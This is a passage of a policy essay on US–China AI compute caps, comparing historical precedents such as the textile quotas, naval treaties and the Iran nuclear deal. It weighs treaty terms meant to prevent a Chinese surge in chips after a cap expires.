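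The European Union and the United States turned their emergency measures into agreements. In June 2005 China promised the EU to limit growth in ten categories to between 8% and 12.5% a year until 2008. The quotas filled so quickly that the two sides had to renegotiate in September, while millions of Chinese-made goods were held up, according to Dawn's *China textile trade booms in 2005*. The American agreement followed in November and covered 34 categories for three years. Clothing imports could generally grow by 10% in 2006, 12.5% in 2007 and 15% in 2008. The United States also admitted most of the goods it had been holding in warehouses, without counting them against the new limits.

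The American deal left out some clothing categories, and in those China's share of American imports had already risen from 12.5% to 41% in nine months, according to Textile World, a trade magazine that took the American mills' side. Some American producers accused Chinese firms of sending goods through Indonesia and Africa under false labels. In November 2005 US customs sent teams to 195 suspicious factories abroad. Seventy had closed, 24 refused to let the inspectors in, and another 50 looked likely to be relabelling goods, but the teams found actual evidence at only three.

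The end of textile quotas is the closest precedent for a Chinese industrial surge after a limit with a known end date. The spare capacity was lawful, and China used it within weeks. The case also shows that China will accept a temporary limit on its own growth in return for something it wants, in this case WTO membership. American customs officers could enforce that limit by stopping trousers at the port, but they could not stop a Chinese company from installing Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. A similar limit on compute growth would therefore work only if Beijing applied it or inspectors could see the chips.

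China was also already very good at making clothes in 2005, whereas it still lacks the machines to make the best chips. Nobody's security depended on the clothing trade, either. American mills lost orders and jobs because of the five-month delay, but in Gan's model of a pause in AI development, five months is most of the time available to respond after the first year and a half.

### Battleships designed under a limit

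The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had much higher stakes. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and fixed the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. The Japanese objected to that ratio from the start, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The London treaty of 1930 barred all three navies from starting new battleships until the end of 1936.

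Japan gave its two years' notice in December 1934. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Tokyo wanted to end the ratio system. A Chinese government that had accepted a freeze on today's chip stocks might come to resent its seven-to-one disadvantage in the same way.

The Japanese navy had already drawn up the first plans for a much larger battleship, the *Yamato*, in 1934. It did so because the treaty was about to expire and the navy wanted to catch up with the United States, according to The Japan Times' *The stuff of legend* (2005). The navy enlarged its dockyards and installed heavy lifting equipment before laying the keel on 4 November 1937, ten months after the limits ended. The *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons, over 80% more than the old limit, and carried 18-inch guns, when the treaty had allowed a maximum of 16 inches.

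The treaty allowed design work, and Japan was not the only country doing it. Britain laid the keels of two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so. The treaty's limits applied to ships, so drawings and docks were latent capacity, as empty data centres would be under a limit on chips.

### An escalator clause with too little information

Britain, France and the United States replaced the expiring limits with a new London treaty in March 1936, after Japan had walked out of the talks. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the 35,000-ton ceiling on each battleship but did not limit how many each navy could have. Each country had to send the others the details of a ship at least four months before laying its keel.

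The negotiators planned for Japan's absence in two ways. First, they set the maximum gun size at 14 inches but allowed it to rise to 16 if Japan or another member of the old treaty had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not accept it. The Americans had waited for Japan's decision and switched their next ships to 16-inch guns. The British, who wanted ships sooner, had already settled on 14-inch guns and ended up with weaker ships.

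The second device was Article 25, the "escalator clause". If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a battleship above the limits, any member could exceed them too. That member first had to tell the others what it planned and why, consult them and wait three months.

In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building oversized ships, and Japan refused to say. The escalator clause required an actual ship, but nobody could prove that one existed. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a violation, but argued that Japan's silence was itself a threat to American security. A separate clause on changed circumstances would only have let the United States alter its building schedule, so it used the escalator clause without that proof, and its partners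 went along.

On 30 June the three countries signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the guns at 16 inches, according to Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament. Japanese naval officials had complained in April that escalation would force them to build bigger ships, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. Japan had already been building the *Yamato* for almost five months when they complained.

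The new ceiling was still about 19,000 tons too low to match the Yamato. An American diplomat had reported in a 1936 telegram, published by the U.S. State Department, that Japan might build 50,000-ton ships and that the British believed it was testing 18-inch guns. But in 1942 American naval intelligence still assumed 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and it learned the real figures only after the war, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020). An escalator clause can release the other parties from a limit, but they need other information to know how much to build.

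The *Yamato* took four years to complete, so Japan's rivals could lose a few months and still respond. A government facing a surge in chips probably could not. The country that prepares first also may not stay ahead. Japan finished two of these giant ships, but the United States commissioned ten new battleships during the war and far more aircraft carriers than Japan, and American aircraft sank both the *Yamato* and its sister ship. The treaties had limited the weapon that mattered most in 1922, and a compute cap could similarly remain in force after the chips it counts have stopped being important.

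### More than fifty nuclear tests in about two months

A limit on training runs looks more like a ban on nuclear testing, because both restrict an activity and leave the equipment in place. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each made a separate promise to stop, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to test again but would announce it first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume unless the West did. France was not part of the arrangement and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

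On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told Soviet weapons scientists of the decision in July, while the Geneva talks were still going on.

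The United States responded with a small underground test on 15 September. It was not ready to test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. It had kept its laboratories open, but it had no test series planned and had let its Pacific test organisation run down. In a televised address that March, President Kennedy said it was impossible to keep the best scientists and large laboratories on standby for years, waiting for another country to break its word.

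Eighteen months later Kennedy made a very similar promise in writing, when he accepted the four safeguards that the Joint Chiefs of Staff required before they would support the 1963 treaty. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The safeguards were an active programme of underground tests, modern laboratories that could keep their scientists, the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of foreign tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

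This promise was more realistic than it would have been in 1958, because underground testing gave the scientists real work to do. A limit on large training runs might preserve skills in a similar way, since engineers could keep running existing models and training smaller ones. A limit on chip stocks would be harder on the companies that make AI chips, because they would lose most of their orders. Nobody knows how well the safeguards would have worked in an emergency, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing.

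The surprise of 1961 did limited damage because the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and could take eight months to respond without losing its ability to deter an attack. Other countries could also detect most nuclear explosions from a distance within hours or days, but a large training run gives off no comparable signal. If compute gave its owner a quick and lasting advantage, a country that needed eight months to restart large training runs after a limit on them ended might be too late.

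### Iran's staggered deadlines

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set limits that were due to end at different times. Iran agreed to restrict its enrichment of uranium, which can fuel power stations or, at high purity, bombs. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many of their sanctions. The main periods started on slightly different dates in 2015 and 2016.

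| Provision | Planned length |
|---|---|
| UN arms embargo | 5 years |
| UN restrictions on missiles | 8 years |
| Right to bring back UN sanctions | 10 years |
| Limit on working centrifuges at Natanz | 10 years |
| Limits on uranium stock and purity | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

Negotiators sensibly let some of the monitoring outlast the limits, so that other countries would still see a build-up. But the right to bring back UN sanctions was due to end about five years before the uranium limits, so a violation in those last years would have had no automatic penalty.

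The deal's critics focused on what Iran could do near the end. The deal lengthened Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. In April 2015 Barack Obama told NPR that a more relevant fear was that by years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and its breakout time "would have shrunk almost down to zero". He added that a future president would understand the Iranian programme better and could still use force. The State Department later said he had been describing what would happen without a deal, but his remark became one of the best-known arguments against the deal.

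The build-up came much earlier than that. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, when the deal permitted 3.67%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90%, and enriching to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach that level. In 2024 the US secretary of state put the breakout time at one or two weeks. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60% uranium.

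Iran could move so quickly because it had kept much of its capacity. The deal let it store thousands of centrifuges under monitoring instead of destroying them, and allowed limited research on better models. The sunset clauses caused less trouble than the early American exit, although Trump left partly because he feared what would happen when they took effect. An end date can weaken an agreement years in advance if it persuades one party that the agreement was never worth keeping.

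### Snapback with seven weeks left

Under snapback, the right to bring back UN sanctions, any country still in the deal could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions then returned after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

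The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but nearly all the other Council members said it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which were still in it, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The right was due to expire on 18 October and the process took 30 days, so they could have waited only about three more weeks and still been sure of finishing.

The three European governments had offered to postpone the deadline by six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They decided Iran had not done enough, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. The approaching expiry gave Iran a reason to negotiate, but it also pushed the Europeans to carry out a threat they might have preferred to keep in reserve. Russia and China called the move invalid and said they would not recognise the sanctions.

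Snapback restored a penalty and the textile safeguard restored a limit, but neither reversed the build-up that had already happened. Sanctions could make Iran poorer but could not remove its uranium or its knowledge of centrifuges.

The Iran deal, like a compute cap, addressed concerns about better machines. Advanced centrifuges shortened Iran's path to a bomb, just as more chips shorten the follower's path in Gan's model. But the deal limited only Iran, and the other parties offered money and trade in return. When the United States left, it gained no new freedom to enrich uranium. An American exit from a compute cap would free both countries to build, and at present American companies would benefit first.

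### Limits that ended without a surge

All four cases involve a build-up, so they cannot show how often a build-up follows the end of a limit. Limits that expire without a surge are less likely to be remembered and are rarely studied much.

The textile figures are more useful here because Brambilla and colleagues followed every category. China's quotas on the goods in the first two steps ended together in January 2002, soon after it joined the WTO. Its exports of those goods then rose by 42% and 32%, which were large increases but far smaller than the 270% of 2005. Quotas had never held China back on many of these goods. Exports grew far more where quotas had been holding China back, even though all of these quotas ended on the same day. In the second group, exports of goods for which China had been filling at least 90% of its quota rose by 825%.

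Japanese car exports to the United States did not surge when Japan's limits on them ended in 1994. Japan had agreed in 1981 to sell Americans no more than 1.68 million cars a year, and it later raised the ceiling. By the late 1980s, Japanese companies had built factories in the United States and no longer needed all of their allowance. Chinese AI companies could similarly get around a cap that counted only chips in China by renting chips abroad, in which case ending the cap would change less than it seemed to.

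Rivals have also sometimes kept to arms limits that had expired. The first American–Soviet agreement on missile launchers expired in October 1977, and both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a successor. The agreement did not limit warheads, though, and both countries put many more of them on their missiles during those years. Russia and the United States also have not rushed to expand their arsenals since New START expired, although less than a year has passed.

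The effect of ending a compute cap therefore depends largely on whether the cap was still holding a country back. A freeze on existing stocks would hold back both countries, because companies in both want more chips than they have. But if both countries had the same ceiling, set near the current American stock, China might take years to reach it. If such a cap expired after five years, the companies with the most unused capacity would probably be American or allied, and they would be the first to expand quickly.

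## Which terms could answer American fears of a Chinese surge after expiry?

One American fear is that China will have more spare factories when a cap ends. Negotiators could try to slow China's compute growth after expiry, make that growth visible, shrink the factory capacity behind it or help the United States match it.

To compare these terms, suppose a stock limit expires when each country has 100 units of AI computing power. Chinese factories can add 150 units a year, and American and allied factories can add 60. With no further limit, China has 250 units a year later and the United States has 160, a gap of 90. The American side builds much faster today, so the example shows what Americans fear could happen later, not what would happen if a cap ended soon.

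### A glide path

The agreement could, for example, include a glide path that limits growth in each country's compute stock to 25% a year for three years after the freeze ends.

| | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, after one year | 250 | 160 | 90 |
| 25% limit, after one year | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| After two years | 156 | 156 | 0 |
| After three years | 195 | 195 | 0 |
| One year after the 25% limit ends | 345 | 255 | 90 |

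There is no gap for three years, because both countries can build fast enough to reach the limit. But if the factories haven't changed, China then adds 150 units and the United States adds 60, so the gap is 90 again. China's lead is 35% instead of 56%, but the limit has mostly delayed the surge by three years.

The glide path is also a cap, and China would have to obey it just when it had expected to be free. If Beijing were willing to do that, the two governments could instead have extended the original freeze. The glide path may still be easier to sign, since companies in both countries could grow a little.

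The United States benefits most if Americans use the three years to build factories. To match China by the end, they would have to raise their output from 60 units a year to 150, or by about 36% a year, while China added no factories. Companies would have little commercial reason to do this, because the limit allows 25, 31 and 39 units of new chips in the three years, enough to keep only 42% to 65% of existing American factories busy. Washington would probably have to pay for the rest of the capacity.

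A longer glide path works better. If the 25% rule continued, it would stop holding back American factories in year five, and China's lead would not reach 90 units until year eight. The parties could therefore end the rule when it no longer constrains either of them, rather than on a fixed date. That would take about nine years in the example, and longer if the factories kept growing.

The permitted growth rate also has to be low enough to prevent a surge. In Plan A, countries hold economic growth to one doubling a year by trading compute permits, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. If a glide path allowed chip stocks to double each year, China could add 100 units in the first year and the United States still only 60. Small differences in growth rates soon produce large differences in size. In an example from Astral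 Codex Ten, if the American economy grew 150% a year and the Chinese economy 100%, America's would be nine times as large after ten years.

Equal percentage growth would suit Beijing only if the two countries started with the same amount of compute. If China had 14 units and the United States 100, roughly the present ratio, 25% annual growth for three years would bring them to 27 and 195. China would have agreed to terms that let the gap nearly double, from 86 units to 168.

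### A safeguard against fast growth

A safeguard clause would leave both countries free to expand their compute after expiry but let either one reimpose a limit if the other's compute grew too fast. China accepted a clause like this for its textiles in 2001.

Suppose either country can invoke the safeguard once the other's stock has grown 40% within a year of expiry. In the example, China crosses that line after a little more than three months. If the procedure then takes five months, as the American textile procedure did, China has 202 units and the United States 141 by the time the new limit applies. A limit based on current stocks would preserve China's lead of 61 units. The agreement should therefore set the limit at the level that triggered the safeguard, here 140 units, and apply it immediately while the two sides argue. China would have to switch off anything it had added beyond that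 level.

Enforcement is the main weakness. To make Beijing comply, Washington would have to threaten to withhold something it controls, such as sales of chips and chipmaking machines or access to rented data centres abroad. If China's factories could add 150 units a year, it might no longer need any of these.

The safeguard might also restrict American companies first. If a cap expired in the early 2030s, they could cross a 40% threshold within months, and Beijing could invoke the clause. A president seems unlikely to order Nvidia's customers to stop installing chips because China had filed a complaint. A percentage threshold is also stricter on the smaller country. If China had 14 units and the United States had 100, China would cross the threshold by adding six, while the United States could add 40. A threshold based on the number of chips would be fairer.

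### Inspections that outlast the cap

The two countries could keep counting each other's chips for several years after the limit ended. Each would declare its large data centres, chip production and new power connections, and let inspectors check the declarations. These measures would not shrink the gap of 90 units, but Washington would see the gap opening from the first months and could respond before it reached that size.

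Monitoring computing power looks affordable. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres. He puts the initial monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology would take a year or two to develop. However, Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as either not started or behind schedule.

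Inspectors must also account for a larger share of chips as stocks grow, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors. If a country has 100 units, inspectors who can account for 99% of them know that it is hiding at most one. At 195 units, they need to account for 99.5% to rule out more than one hidden unit. This would matter for enforcing a glide path, but less once all limits had ended, because a hidden chip would then break no rule.

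Beijing would probably object to foreigners entering its data centres once there was no limit to check. Friedman warns that either country might use inspections to collect intelligence. The parties could meet much of this objection by counting only the chips that leave the factories and not monitoring what they are used for. Those counts would also give the earliest warning of a surge, because chips leave the factory before they can be installed.

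But Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome officials from Beijing at TSMC, so the agreement would need neutral auditors and the consent of governments that had not negotiated it.

A country planning a surge could expel the inspectors, as Russia in effect did under New START, but the expulsion would at least give its rival some warning. Continued counting is the least demanding of these terms, and neither a safeguard nor a glide path could work without it.

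### Limits on stored chips and spare factories

Stored chips are the easier half of the problem. If the agreement counts every AI chip from the day it leaves the factory, a chip in a warehouse uses part of the allowance just like one in a data centre. Inspectors would need good factory records of both chips and the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms have stockpiled before.

Limiting factory capacity would do far more. If the agreement had held each country's capacity to 60 units a year, both would have 160 units one year after expiry. If it had let China's capacity reach 100 units a year, the gap would be 40 units. The protection would last until China could build and equip new factories, which takes at least a year even if the buildings are ready.

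It is hard to decide which factories should count. A ban on idle capacity would miss busy phone-chip lines that could switch to AI chips, while a limit on all advanced production would restrict the phone industry. Lines for high-bandwidth memory are a better target because far fewer ordinary products use it. Limiting them might restrain a surge without affecting most civilian production, as long as nobody found another way to feed data to the processors.

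This term would require the largest concessions from China. Friedman says the Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, economic growth and the modernisation of its armed forces. Beijing would give up its main answer to American export controls, possibly while those controls were still in force. The United States would also have to limit its own side by persuading TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to stop expanding some of their most profitable lines.

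### Conditions in place of an expiry date

If the cap ended only when AI had passed an agreed safety test, nobody would know years ahead when to have factories ready for a surge. Keeping spare capacity for an unknown date costs more than keeping it for a known one. That extra cost would discourage only factories that would stand idle until the cap ended, not a memory plant that earns money from phones in the meantime.

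A safety test also doesn't measure who is ahead. If researchers solved the technical problem in a year when China could build more than twice as fast as the United States, the cap would end at a bad time for Washington. The parties could reduce this risk by raising the limit gradually after each test, as Finke proposes, and by waiting a year between a pass and the first increase. Without the wait, a company that knew it was about to pass could order its chips before anyone else.

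Conditions for ending the cap are also open to manipulation. Finke suggests that if the agreement required a period without AI incidents before the cap could end, someone who wanted to keep it could cause them. One database he cites recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors, so a strict version of this condition might never be met even if no one was trying to prolong the cap. If the condition were a joint AI project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

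A condition requiring researchers to fully explain the outputs of an AI system above a set level of ability would be harder to fake. Finke describes this idea but notes that nobody has agreed on a precise version.

If negotiators made expiry depend on the balance of capacity to add chips, the United States could prolong the cap by building fewer factories. The cap might, for instance, continue while either country had more than 55% of the two countries' combined capacity. China has 71% in the example, so the cap would stay. Beijing would surely see the condition as an American veto over expiry.

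### Data centres that the other side can disable

Plan A's reversible data centres would undo a surge instead of preventing it. The plan would make each side's chips depend on codes from the rival. It would also put new American data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the staff would destroy the chips before the other side's forces could take them.

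Kokotajlo prefers this to a plan in which China would have to fire missiles at data centres in northern Virginia, which could easily start a world war. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that sites farther from the rival would be more dangerous, because their owner might try to defend them or the rival might decide that attacking them was too much trouble.

If the agreement collapsed, each country would still have the older chips it keeps in storage, so the United States would regain its old lead. The parties could add specialised chips that can run only safer AI models.

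This would appeal to an American worried about China's chip stock, but it does much less about Chinese factories. Suppose both countries had grown to 195 units and fell back to 100 when the deal collapsed. China could still add 150 units in the next year and the United States 60, so the gap would be 90 again. That is why Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the factories would have to be eliminated too.

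The mechanism also suits a sudden collapse better than a planned expiry. Neither country would want to destroy valuable data centres just because an agreement had expired. If the codes were still needed after expiry, each country would need its rival's permission to use its own newest chips, so the cap would in effect continue. And if the cap had frozen both stocks, there would be few new chips to disable.

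Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat, and says the comparison with nuclear deterrence supports his doubt. The United States doesn't attack Russia with nuclear weapons because Russia would retaliate. By the same logic, China would leave American data centres alone even if America cheated, because America would destroy China's in return. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He imagines a new president who believes American companies' claims that they can build superintelligence safely, while other governments have doubts but are unwilling to wreck the world economy over them. He replies that they would hold back only if the danger seemed modest, but this is little comfort because they could be wrong about the danger.

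The critical essay on *AI 2040* suggests that Beijing might also trigger the destruction simply to get ahead, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Kokotajlo relies on the enormous cost to prevent anyone from using the threat in a quarrel over tariffs. But the same cost makes governments reluctant to act against a real violation, and it is hard to see how negotiators could set it high enough to prevent misuse yet low enough that governments would still respond to violations.

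The essay adds that radar can show whether nuclear missiles are coming, but experts might disagree for days about whether a dangerous AI programme was running. Friedman thinks such exposed and valuable sites would tempt governments to seize or sabotage them early, or to destroy them after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because some weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive a first strike.

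Host countries would also have to agree. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes Kyle Corbitt's remark that Canadian voters would never let China build thousands of data centres there, especially if the reason was that Canada is an easy target. Zvi thinks they might if the money was good enough. Kokotajlo would choose another country, and expects several to volunteer in return for part ownership or a view of what the data centres were doing. But a host could also destroy the chips itself, so the US and China would both have to trust a third government. Davidson sees a further problem if Europe catches up, because its data centres could not all be within easy reach of both the US and China. Each would have to rely on the other to destroy some of them.

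Even if everything worked, China would end up stronger than before. Davidson points out that it would still have the published algorithms, and probably much better chip technology, after the new data centres were gone. He still thinks the plan reduces the danger from AI more than it increases the danger from China. An American whose main fear is China would probably disagree.

### American readiness

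The United States could prepare for expiry without asking China for anything. Congress or the states could approve data-centre sites in advance, utilities could connect them to the grid, and the government could pay chipmakers to reserve production for the first year after the cap.

If American companies needed six months to start installing chips, they would have 130 units after the first year instead of 160, and China's lead would be 120 instead of 90. Having sites ready would prevent that delay, but it could not reduce the lead below 90, because American factories would still make only 60 units a year. If the government also paid for enough extra factory capacity to make 100 a year, the lead would fall to 50.

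A stock limit could help keep those factories open if it let companies replace old chips. If companies with a stock of 100 units replaced a fifth of their computing power each year, they would order 20 units a year, enough to keep a third of the American factories in the example busy. The limit would have to apply to computing power, not the number of chips, or each replacement of an old chip with a faster one would raise total computing power.

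A Congress looking for savings might cut funding for readiness, because empty sites and reserved production cost money every year and show no benefit until the cap ends. President Kennedy had a similar worry about keeping nuclear laboratories on standby.

Spare American capacity could also look like preparation for a breakout. Beijing would see the powered sites and spare factories and want its own. Washington cannot sensibly demand a ban on China's idle factories while paying for its own, so it would have to choose between limiting spare capacity on both sides and permitting it on both. A ban would leave both countries slower to build after expiry. If both kept spare capacity, the first year after expiry would go better for whichever had more, which in the example is China.

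### Export controls after expiry

If American export controls reduced China's capacity in the example from 150 units a year to 110, the gap after one year would be 50 instead of 90. An American who wants to prevent a surge would therefore want the controls to continue after the cap expires, or to resume at that point if Washington had relaxed them as part of the deal. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes an earlier set of American chip rules in similar terms, as a way to ensure that China never reached "escape velocity" in AI.

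Controls that return at expiry would protect less than controls that were never lifted, because China would keep the chips and machines it had bought in the meantime, and its engineers would have learned to use them.

Americans can't be sure that export controls will last until expiry, and Beijing can't be sure that Washington would keep a promise to lift them. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for a 15% levy. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warns that other companies might also pay to escape restrictions. Mario Morales of the research firm IDC told Fortune (2025) that the deal showed national security "is not really the issue". Setting the schedule in an act of Congress would help with both problems.

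Badly enforced export controls could prevent a deal. Kokotajlo says Washington should either enforce them properly or repeal them, because smuggling scatters chips to places the Chinese government may not know about. Beijing might then be unable to prove it had declared all its chips, even if it wanted to.

### What Beijing would want in return

China might not think it needs a deal. The essay on *AI 2040* lists areas where China already leads, including batteries, power plants, industrial robots and older kinds of chips, and expresses doubt that such a confident country would accept very intrusive terms to avoid falling behind. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal. That is true, but catching up would also give China more reason to refuse terms designed to slow it down.

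If the two countries did negotiate, a Chinese official would probably raise three objections. The first is lasting inequality. Friedman expects Beijing to see a deal as containment if it preserved a decisive American lead. One answer would be to let China's compute grow faster. If the United States started with 100 units of compute and grew 10% a year while China started with 14 and grew 40%, they would have 161 and 75 after five years. America's lead would fall from seven to one to about two to one. Washington could accept this more easily if China limited its production lines for high-bandwidth memory in return, because China would be closer at expiry but less able to race ahead.

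The second objection is that China might refuse foreign inspection. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry that outsiders could not inspect. Each country could admit the same number of inspectors, from states that both accepted, and keep them out of military sites. Chips could be hidden at those sites, though factory counts would show if large numbers had gone missing.

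The third is continued export controls, which the two sides could trade over most directly. Washington could ease the controls in steps as inspectors confirmed China's declarations, and restore them automatically if China expelled the inspectors. Friedman suggests conditional relief of this kind, along with an outside body to settle disputes. Beijing would want that body to decide whether a violation had occurred, because otherwise Washington could restore the controls whenever it liked. Beijing would also want the safeguard and the growth limit to apply equally to American companies.

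### A short term with safeguards or a long one with an easy exit

Negotiators could combine these terms in many ways, including the following two packages. The first freezes chip stocks for five years, then allows 25% growth a year for three more. Inspectors count chips for five years after the freeze ends, the limit includes stored chips, and either country must give 12 months' notice to leave early. The second package freezes stocks for twenty years but lets either country leave on four months' notice, with no duties afterwards.

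*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites one forecaster's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, this estimate gives the chances in the table, although an easy exit would probably lower the second figure.

| | Five years with safeguards | Twenty years with easy exit |
|---|---|---|
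| Notice before an early exit | 12 months | 4 months |
| Growth limit after the freeze | 25% a year for three years | None |
| Chip counts after the freeze | Five years | None |
| Chance that all limits run their course | 57% | 25% |
| Greatest exposure | After year eight | When one country's factories pull ahead |

Under the second package, China would have the best reason to give notice in the late 2030s, which is also when the United States might most need the protection the package seems to offer. China could prepare its buildings in advance and begin adding 150 units a year four months after giving notice. A year after the limit ended, China would have 250 units, while the United States would still have 100 if it had prepared nothing and needed two years to build data centres. The gap would be 150 units instead of 90. Washington might foresee this and leave first, so the cap would be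 most likely to collapse when the two countries drew level.

Under the first package, a deal signed in 2027 would freeze stocks until 2032 and limit growth until 2035. Even on assumptions that favour China, its chip output would probably not match Nvidia's before about 2037. The package would therefore end before the feared surge became likely, and would leave Americans with two more years of chip counts and whatever they had built themselves. Its main weakness is that a party could leave early. The agreement should keep inspectors in place for a few years after any departure, or most of the safeguards would end with the cap.

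The first package answers the American fear better, but it would constrain the United States first. In 2032 the companies best able to grow by more than 25% a year would almost certainly be American, so in their early years the safeguards would protect China. That might persuade Beijing to sign, but it would also give Nvidia and its customers a strong reason to lobby against the deal.
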